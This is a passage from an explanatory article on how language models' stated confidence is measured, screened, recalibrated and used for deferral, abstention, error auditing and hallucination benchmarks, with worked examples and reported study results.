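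Noise in the ratings and stable influences unrelated to correctness both lower the ratio, so it cannot separate them. It also doesn't show the direction of miscalibration. Servajean and Servajean describe someone who states 100% on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one. If half the answers are correct, this person has perfect discrimination and is 49.5 points overconfident. Someone who states 1% on the correct answers and 0% on the wrong ones has the same discrimination but is 49.5 points underconfident.

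Dai and Wang used meta-d′ to compare confidence scales. It was highest on a scale from 0 to 20 and lowest on one from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2 scored 1.92 on the 0–20 scale and 1.84 on the usual 0–100 scale, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.52 and 1.42. These improvements are modest. The method may also explain part of the lower meta-d′ on coarse scales. Dai and Wang counted a rating as high only if it exceeded a fixed cut-off, such as 90% of the scale, so a 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 would count as low confidence.

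Their tasks also lacked the two-choice structure that meta-d′ requires. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that if researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two things to distinguish, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ stays near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead measured the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, which works for any kind of question. Across four small models answering trivia questions, with confidence read from the probability of the generated text, this share ranged from 15% to 30%.

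Earlier versions of that paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli later found that the automatic marking had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With better marking, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative.

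Marking errors like these also affect the mean gap. If Mistral's average confidence had been 56%, the original marks would have made it look 13 points overconfident. Repeating the questions would not have revealed the problem, because the same marking errors would have recurred.

### Screening for uninformative confidence

All of these analyses assume that stated confidence varies between questions. If a model states nearly the same confidence for every question, a slope or a repeatability estimate depends on a few exceptions. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a precaution from personality testing, where clinicians check for careless or uniform answering before they interpret a questionnaire.

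Cacioli gave 20 models 524 tasks. After most answers, each model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet on its being correct. Cacioli classed a model's responses as invalid if any of these held:

- it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers;
- it withdrew at least half of its correct answers;
- it withdrew at least half of the answers on tasks where at least 85% of models kept theirs;
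- it withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones.

DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed. Among the other 16 models, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18. It was statistically significant for 14 of the 16, but still weak. None of the four failed models had a significant positive correlation, and DeepSeek-R1's was −0.80, which would mean it systematically withdrew its correct answers.

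DeepSeek-R1's correlation should be treated with caution. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), a later paper by Cacioli, reports that every dramatic result in its first version came from values the software had filled in rather than from the models' replies. The two papers share a code repository, so the same fault may have affected this correlation.

A model can fail the screen without being overconfident or even badly calibrated. The exact model from the first section always has at least a 60% chance of being right. If it kept every answer that was more likely right than wrong, it would keep all 100, including the 25 wrong ones, and fail. Its keep-or-withdraw choices would carry no information, but its stated percentages would be perfectly calibrated. A model can also pass when its choices carry no information. In Cacioli's simulations, a policy that kept 80% of answers at random passed.

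The corrected analysis in *Screen Before You Interpret* found a similar contrast in real models. Splitting stated confidence at the midpoint of the scale was nearly useless because almost every answer fell in the upper half, but the ranking of answers by stated confidence was often still informative.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) first rejects data in which confidence is degenerate. It then requires at least five answers in every cell of the table of confidence against correctness, since three wrong answers give almost no evidence about how a model rates its errors. It applies thresholds like those above, with a margin for sampling error, only to data that pass both checks. Researchers should run these two checks before dividing a slope by repeatability, because both numbers are unreliable when confidence is nearly constant.

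## Deferral and abstention on single answers

Someone who receives an answer from a model must either accept it or pass it on for checking. They can see the model's stated confidence but not the true chance that the answer is correct, so they need to know how often answers with that stated confidence are correct.

### The cost threshold

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $c_e$, deferring costs $c_d$, and accepting a correct answer costs nothing. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, accepting it costs $(1-p)c_e$ on average. This is less than the cost of deferral when

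$$p > 1-\frac{c_d}{c_e}.$$

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived this kind of rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input, a choice now known as the *reject option*. In Chow's rule, $p$ is the probability of the most likely class given everything the system observes. A language model's user often has only the stated confidence, so for them $p$ is the accuracy of answers stated at that confidence.

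If an error carries a penalty of 20 and deferral a penalty of 2, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so they can be measured in any shared unit, such as dollars or minutes.

The cost of deferral should include the reviewer's own mistakes. If the reviewer gets a share $h$ of the deferred questions wrong, and those errors cost as much as the model's, deferral costs $c_d + hc_e$ and the threshold falls by $h$. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. Reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard questions, so an error rate measured over all questions may be too low for the deferred ones.

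### Why a regression effect still costs the user

In the earlier case of noise alone, answers stated at 95% confidence are right 85% of the time. With the losses above, accepting one of these answers loses 0.15 × 20 = 3 on average and deferring loses 2, so the user should defer. A user who took the 95% at face value would expect to lose only 0.05 × 20 = 1 by accepting. They would therefore accept, and lose 1 more per answer on average than if they had deferred.

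The reversed curve gives the wrong decision here. In the same case, average confidence is 0.70 + 0.6(P − 0.70) for a true chance P. Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for P gives 1.12, which is impossible for a probability. Anyone who rounded it down to 1 would treat the answer as certain and accept it. This method ignores the many questions with a lower true chance whose confidence was raised to 95% by random error.

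The table applies both methods to an answer stated at 95% in each of the four earlier cases.

| Case | Accuracy at a stated 95% | Average cost of accepting | Right decision | "True chance" from inverting the reversed line | Decision it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 85% | 3.0 | Defer | 112% | Accept |
| Clustering near the top | 77.5% | 4.5 | Defer | 153% | Accept |
| Real overextremity | 80% | 4.0 | Defer | 86% | Defer |
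| Partial information | 95% | 1.0 | Accept | 139% | Accept |

Inverting the line can also mislead a user whose model is perfectly calibrated. In the partial-information case, answers stated at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so accepting one has an expected loss of 4. The inverted line gives a 98% chance that the answer is right, so the user would accept it.

With noise alone, the mean gap is zero, but no stated confidence would justify accepting an answer at these costs, because the line reaches only 88% accuracy at a stated 100%. (A real curve may bend near the top, so a user should check the accuracy there directly.)

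### What recalibration repairs

The usual remedy is *recalibration*. Researchers collect answers marked right or wrong, work out the accuracy at each level of stated confidence, and replace the stated number with that accuracy. One method, *isotonic regression*, finds the best-fitting replacement values that never fall as stated confidence rises. In the noise-only case, recalibration would change a stated 95% to 85%, and the cost rule would then give the right decision. Recalibration works the same way whether the original gap came from noise, exaggeration or an inflated average, so nobody has to separate these causes first.

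Recalibrating a model's stated confidence can work very well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models how sure they were of their answers to multiple-choice factual questions, using ten verbal categories such as "likely" and "almost certain". The expected calibration error (ECE) was 16 to 27 points. They report that isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 separate questions, reduced it to between 0.5 and 3.2 points, though their table gives 0.1 for GPT-4o.

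But recalibration did not make the models' verbal confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, and a strictly increasing rescaling can't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can also merge neighbouring confidence levels, which creates ties but never reverses the order of two answers.

GPT-4o, for example, got 63.7% of the questions right, and its verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Because that confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, most of the recalibrated values must lie close to 64%. A user who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would rightly defer nearly all of them, so the model would save them almost no work.

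Ranking answers better requires a signal other than the verbal rating. In the same study, the probability that each of the four models assigned to its chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones better than its verbal rating did. For GPT-4o, this probability had an AUROC of 0.75.

Recalibration also requires enough marked answers near the threshold. Suppose a user wants 95% assurance that the error rate at some level of confidence is below 10%. They need at least 29 marked answers at that level, even if all of them are right, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For an error rate below 1%, they need at least 299. Someone who tries several thresholds on the same data needs a stricter test, since one threshold may look best by chance. The corrected numbers hold only while the mix of questions stays much the same.

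### Error rate against the share of answers accepted

A *risk–coverage curve* shows how much deferral can gain. The user accepts answers in order of confidence, starting with the highest, and the curve plots the error rate among the accepted answers against the share accepted. If confidence discriminates well between correct and wrong answers, the curve starts near zero and rises as the user accepts less confident answers. If confidence does not discriminate at all, the curve is flat.

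The table compares four models that each get 75% of their answers right. The mixed model is the one from the opening example, with its two stated values recalibrated to 84% and 66%, so all four models have an ECE of zero. The last column uses a penalty of 20 for an error and 4 for a deferral, which gives a threshold of 80%.

| Model | AUROC | Error rate with half accepted | Error rate with three-quarters accepted | Lowest average cost per question |
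|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Mixed, recalibrated | 0.62 | 16% | 22% | 3.6 |
| Exact | 0.70 | 10% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Knows which answers are wrong | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

Accepting everything would give a loss of 5 per question, and deferring everything would give a loss of 4. The model that always states 75% can't improve on deferring everything. The recalibrated mixed model reduces that loss by 0.4 and the exact model reduces it by 1.0. These differences come entirely from discrimination.

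Recalibration does not change the mixed model's curve. It changes a decision only when the stated and corrected confidence fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the user accepts the same fifty answers whether they see the stated 90% or the corrected 84%. If the loss from deferring were 2.6, the threshold would be 87%. A user who saw 90% would then accept those answers, with an average loss of 3.2 each, while a user who saw 84% would defer them and reduce the average loss by 0.6 per answer.

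Chow also showed that, if a system's probabilities are right, its error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects at each threshold, without marking any answers. Each answer accepted with a 90% chance of being right adds a tenth of an error on average, and adding these up over all accepted answers gives the expected number of errors. This total is too low for the mixed model before recalibration, because its stated 90% is too high.

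Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reduce a similar curve to one number. They discard the least confident answers step by step and average the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. When confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, this average equals the model's overall accuracy, so a more accurate model can score higher even if its confidence ranks its answers less well. The whole curve is more useful for comparing models for deferral, particularly near the share of answers that people can check.

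### Models that decide for themselves

To decide whether to abstain, the model has to compare its confidence with a threshold. It can therefore fail because its confidence is wrong or because it doesn't act on its confidence.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found mainly the first problem. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A model earned $1 for a correct submission, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline any contract. Accepting therefore maximised expected profit whenever the model's chance of success was above 50%. The model stated its likelihood of success before each decision and learned whether it had succeeded after each accepted contract.

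The models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers found the stated likelihood that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and this cut-off correctly predicted almost every decision. But the estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have declined.

This is a fairly weak test of rationality. The researchers fitted the cut-offs to the decisions, so the result shows that each model used a consistent threshold, but not necessarily the most profitable one. Each model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision in the same reply, which may have made the two agree more. The size of the overconfidence is also hard to interpret, because the researchers drew half the tasks from those that every model solved and half from those that every model failed. However, every model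 also overestimated its success on the full set of 1,140 tasks, which was not selected by outcome.

Some models made better decisions after experiencing failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate for these tasks, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, and its average confidence estimate was still well above 50%. It earned more by accepting contracts only when its estimate was higher than it had previously required, which has much the same effect as recalibration. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit.

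Barkan and colleagues always set the reward and the penalty at $1, so their experiment can't show whether models adjust when the penalty for errors rises. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. A correct answer earned one point and abstaining earned nothing. For a penalty of $\lambda$, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the same cost rule, because abstaining scores one point less than a correct answer and an error scores $1+\lambda$ points less. A penalty of 9 gives the 90% threshold from the earlier example.

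The models answered almost every question even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence stayed much the same. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's normalised score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was far too high for the threshold to work. DeepSeek-V3.2 stated an average confidence of 85% with an ECE of 74 points, so many of its wrong answers passed the threshold. Applying the threshold externally fixes a model's failure to act on its confidence, but the confidence still needs to be recalibrated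 first.

### Changing confidence and changing the threshold

In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, models appeared to make better use of their confidence. The researchers had each model answer questions without an option to abstain, then repeated the questions with that option. In the second round, they warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, measured by the probability of its chosen option, predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or topic did.

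To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and its activity on 25 where that preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 7.0% of questions when the difference was added and 66.5% when it was subtracted. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

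This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and that researchers can adjust it. It is less certain that this something is confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the adjustment may have pushed the model directly toward or away from abstaining.

Abstaining also improved accuracy only slightly. In the low-confidence condition, Gemma answered a third of the questions and was right on 59.2% of them. In the high-confidence condition, it answered 93% and was right on 53.7%. Withholding answers to a further 60% of the questions therefore lowered its error rate by only 5.5 points, a nearly flat risk–coverage curve. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 63.7% to 69.1%, when it withheld more than half of its answers.

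In another experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold that ranged from 0% to 100% across prompts. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, though Gemma did so reliably only after the researchers had tried 20 rewordings of the prompt. The results may differ from those of the penalty experiment partly because the models were given the threshold and didn't have to work it out from a penalty.

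The models did not follow the instruction exactly. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to abstaining as the threshold passes 80%. Instead, DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 76%, Qwen at 67% and GPT-4o at 46%. The switch was also gradual. The prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which makes deferring seem to have little downside and may explain some of GPT-4o's caution. Someone who sets a 90% threshold in a prompt therefore cannot assume that the answers have a 90% chance of being right.

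The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen option. This agrees with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks whether a model later commits to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. A model can therefore abstain in line with its confidence and still withhold correct answers.

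### Explicit confidence targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most benchmarks reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Since an error scores the same as abstaining, the threshold under the cost rule is zero, and any chance of being right justifies a guess. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure.

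They propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. A target of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. (For a target of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%.)

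The proposal makes the right behaviour explicit, but the experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that announcing penalties does little unless developers also train models to respond to them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for this training. It reports that an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour at different targets, and that its own method teaches models to adjust their decisions without an outside rule. An outside rule still has a practical advantage, because the user can compare the model's stated confidence with marked answers and correct it, and has much less to correct when the model only answers or abstains.

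Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use a prompt instead of training. They ask the model for its confidence, tell it the payoffs, and give it five principles about honesty and evidence, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%.

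Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer. They scored abstention by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of correct answers given, then subtracting 1. A perfect score is 1, and random abstention scores 0. They compared I-CALM with a simple threshold on stated confidence that accepted the same share of answers. The payoffs in the last column below follow from the published shares and error rates.

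| Model, on trivia questions | Share answered | Error rate among answers given | Abstention score, I-CALM | Abstention score, simple threshold | Average payoff with I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 52% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Zong and colleagues report that their method improved the abstention score by 28.7% on average. The score fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so the average depends mostly on Llama, the weakest model. The method seems to help some models choose which answers to withhold.

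However, all three models set their thresholds too low. A model that abstained on every question would earn 0.40 per question, more than any of them did. GPT-5 mini would have earned about 0.45 with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, because it then answered only 29% of the questions and got 78% of those right. The same instruction made Llama abstain on almost every question.

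The models also responded more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%, but GPT-5 mini's error rate among the answers it gave stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered that rate to 28.5%. This fits the penalty experiment and suggests that users should treat announced payoffs as a rough way to encourage abstention. They would still need marked answers to find the model's actual threshold.

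### How people read a model's confidence

Many users never see a confidence score and judge an answer by how the model explains it, so the relevant confidence is their own estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measured how well 301 people could judge whether a language model's answers were right. Each person saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, distinguished them better on the same questions (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78).

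Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that models could give people useful information by matching their wording to their internal confidence, though the researchers only simulated this matching with existing ratings and did not test it on new participants.

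Better estimates did not lead to better final answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only if the person, or whoever they pass it to, is more likely to get it right. Under the cost rule, deferring to a reviewer who is wrong 67% of the time would be worse than accepting almost any answer.

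If a system shows its confidence, its designers must still choose which probability to display. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. They first practised with feedback, then saw predictions from an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged new images alone. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

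Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. They gave fewer extreme judgments, and their average squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy improved by about three percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

The experiment tested what people learned for their own later judgments, not whether they accepted the right predictions, and it used an image classifier instead of a language model. A confidence score that helps people learn caution may be a poor guide to when they should defer. If a system states 80% confidence for answers that are right 94% of the time, a user who accepts only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% will send them all to a reviewer. If the penalty is 20 for an error and 2 for a deferral, deferring each of those answers adds 0.8 to the average penalty compared with accepting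 it.

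## Auditing missed errors and changing question mixes

An auditor checks a whole system instead of a single answer, and measures the miss rate, which is the share of the model's wrong answers that pass the confidence threshold and reach users. To find it, the auditor has to start from the wrong answers and look at the confidence the model gave them.

The auditor uses the miss rate to measure what share of a model's errors get through. That share can be large even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and the people who deal with the consequences need to know it. The miss rate can't test calibration, because grouping answers by whether they were correct makes even sound confidence look wrong.

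The counterpart to the miss rate is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of right answers that the threshold sends for checking. In the opening example, the mixed model has a miss rate of 32%, compared with 20% for the exact model, and a false-alarm rate of 44% (33 of its 75 right answers), compared with 40%.

### Two ways to split one table

The user and the auditor both work from the same counts. These are the mixed model's:

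| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| 60% | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The user needs the table's rows to see how often answers at a given stated confidence are right, which is 42 out of 50 at 90%. To see how many errors were stated with high confidence, the auditor needs the columns, where eight of the 25 wrong answers were stated at 90%.

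Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, built the evaluation of weather forecasts on tables of this kind. They start from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which records how often each combination occurs, and split it in two ways. If $f$ is the forecast and $x$ the outcome, then

$$p(f,x)=p(x\mid f)\,p(f)=p(f\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The *calibration-refinement factorization*, $p(x\mid f)\,p(f)$, combines how often the event follows each forecast with how often the forecaster issues that forecast. The *likelihood-base rate factorization*, $p(f\mid x)\,p(x)$, combines how often each forecast preceded a given outcome with how common that outcome is. For a language model, $f$ is the stated confidence and $x$ is whether the answer is right, so the base rate is the model's accuracy, $a$.

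Since both products equal the same joint distribution, dividing by $p(f)$ gives Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{right}\mid f)=\frac{p(f\mid\text{right})\,a}{p(f\mid\text{right})\,a+p(f\mid\text{wrong})\,(1-a)}.$$

The mixed model has an accuracy of 75%, and it assigns 90% confidence to 56% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. The formula gives 0.42/(0.42 + 0.08), or 84%, which matches the top row of the table.

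One can therefore convert either split into the other, but only with both of its parts. Calculating how reliable the accepted answers are requires the accuracy as well as the miss rate and false-alarm rate, and calculating the miss rate from a reliability diagram requires the number of answers in each bin.

### The same flags on easier and harder questions

Suppose a model flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A flag could be a stated confidence below the threshold or any other warning. The table applies these rates to two sets of 1,000 questions.

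| | Model right on 80% | Model right on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right, not flagged | 720 | 450 |
| Right, flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong, not flagged | 80 | 200 |
| Wrong, flagged | 120 | 300 |
| Accuracy of unflagged answers | 90% | 69% |
| Accuracy of flagged answers | 40% | 14% |

The model detects its errors equally well on both sets, with a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. But an unflagged answer is much less reliable on the harder set, because there are more errors to miss.

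The calculation is easier in odds. A right answer goes unflagged 90% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, so not being flagged multiplies an answer's odds of being right by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 9 to 1 (90%), and even odds (50%) become 2.25 to 1 (69%).

With the earlier penalties of 20 for an error and 2 for a deferral, an answer needs at least a 90% chance of being right to be worth accepting. Unflagged answers just reach that threshold on the easier set. On the harder set, accepting an unflagged answer incurs an average penalty of about 6.2, so the user should defer those answers too, even though the flags work as well as before.

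Weather forecasters also use a *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings not followed by an event. Despite the similar name, it belongs to the user's reading. Here it falls from 40% on the easier set to 14% on the harder one, which could make the flags seem to have improved. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, warns that such measures depend strongly on how common the event is, and considers them inappropriate for comparing forecasts across situations where that frequency differs.

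### When flag rates carry over

The example assumes the harder set has more errors of the same kind. If so, an auditor can measure the miss rate and false-alarm rate once, then use Bayes' rule to predict how often unflagged answers are correct at any accuracy.

Audits also take less work this way. Estimating a miss rate requires many wrong answers, and a model that is right 95% of the time produces only 200 in 4,000 questions. If the miss rate is 40%, the standard error is about ten points with 25 wrong answers and about 3.5 points with 200. An auditor who already has a store of marked answers can draw 200 wrong ones and 200 right ones at random and compare their stated confidence. Sampling by outcome doesn't bias either flag rate, though it would invalidate a reliability diagram. The auditor then needs only the true accuracy to work out how reliable the accepted answers are.

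The flag rates change when the mix of error types changes. Suppose half the original errors were guesses, of which the model flagged 90%, and half were firm misconceptions, of which it flagged 30%, giving the overall 60%. If misconceptions make up 90% of the errors on a new question set, the model flags only 36% of all errors there. At 50% accuracy, 58% of its unflagged answers would then be right, instead of the predicted 69%.

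The opposite assumption is that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same when the question mix changes. Unflagged answers would still be 90% correct and flagged ones 40% correct, and a harder set would contain more flagged answers. The two assumptions give very different predictions for a set on which the model is right half the time.

| | Original set, 80% right | 50% right, flag rates carry over | 50% right, accuracy at each level carries over |
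|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers flagged | 20% | 35% | 80% |
| Accuracy of unflagged answers | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 64% |

The exact model fits the opposite assumption, since it always states its true chance of being right. If we change its questions from an even mix to one in which 80% have a true chance of 60%, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time. But its miss rate falls from 20% to 6%, and its false-alarm rate rises from 40% to 73%. A change in a miss rate may therefore come from the questions rather than the model.

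On LifeEval, DeepSeek-R1's confidence followed the true chance of a correct answer, so its accuracy at each confidence level should change little with question difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence whether the questions were hard or easy. A threshold would therefore flag about the same share of its answers on any question set, but the flags would be nearly useless. In medicine, the calibration of a diagnostic test can also shift with the patients, the place and the period, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Diagnostic accuracy and prediction*.

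An auditor can count the share of flagged answers without marking any, and this share helps to decide between the assumptions. If the model flags 35% of its answers on a new set, constant flag rates imply an accuracy of 50%, while constant accuracy at each level implies 72.5%. The auditor can tell these apart by marking 100 randomly chosen answers, which estimates the accuracy with a standard error of about five points. If the result fits neither, the auditor has to measure the rates again.

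### Hallucination rates

Some benchmarks let a model abstain and then score how often it answered when abstaining would have been better. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then classes each reply as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). The benchmark's two main measures of reliability are

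$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{Omniscience Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the questions. The model actually gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

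The hallucination rate resembles a miss rate with abstention as the flag, except that nobody knows whether a withheld answer would have been right. If the model in the flagging example abstained instead of flagging, its hallucination rate would be 80/280, or 29%, on the easier set and 200/550, or 36%, on the harder one, even though its miss rate is 40% on both. Asking for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, would give the true miss rate.

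A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give unreliable answers. The table uses Jackson and colleagues' results from the benchmark's launch. The last column and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from their published figures and leave out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
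| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate here, but the highest share of wrong answers among the questions it attempted. It lacked so much of the relevant knowledge that even its few attempts were wrong more often than right.

Models are easier to compare when their accuracy is similar. Kalai and colleagues give results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, while o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. Artificial Analysis's formula gives them hallucination rates of 33% and 99%, and nearly all of this difference comes from how often each model abstains.

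A high hallucination rate is not enough to show that a model is overconfident. The Omniscience Index rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so the exact model, whose chance is never below 60%, should answer every question. Its hallucination rate would then be 100%, although its confidence is perfectly calibrated and its decisions are the best possible under the index. The Decoder, a technology news site, therefore went too far in interpreting a high hallucination rate as a sign of "overconfidence, not ignorance".

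A very low hallucination rate can be just as uninformative, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. In a mid-2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The index is harder to exploit in this way, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would still have scored zero on it and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested.

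A different model leads on each of three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (autumn 2026). Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index (54). The published figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, while Fable answered 68% correctly and 22% incorrectly. Fable is the better choice of these two only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The hallucination rate isn't enough to choose between them because it doesn't account for the value of right answers.

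### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts by cases picked for their outcome can reward bad forecasters, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. People often do this, since they tend to wait until after a disaster to ask who predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which they had not warned of. They were acquitted three years later.

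Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity made up of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. A "perfect" forecaster knows and reports the predictable part. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5 standard deviations of the simulated quantity before reporting it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
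| Ignores the predictable part, always says 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the largest error over all cases but the smallest among the highest outcomes. Those outcomes are high mostly because of chance, so an honest forecast of them looks too low. The extremist's forecast would be above the cut-off for the top 5% of outcomes about 93% of the time, but anyone who looks only at that top 5% would miss the false alarms.

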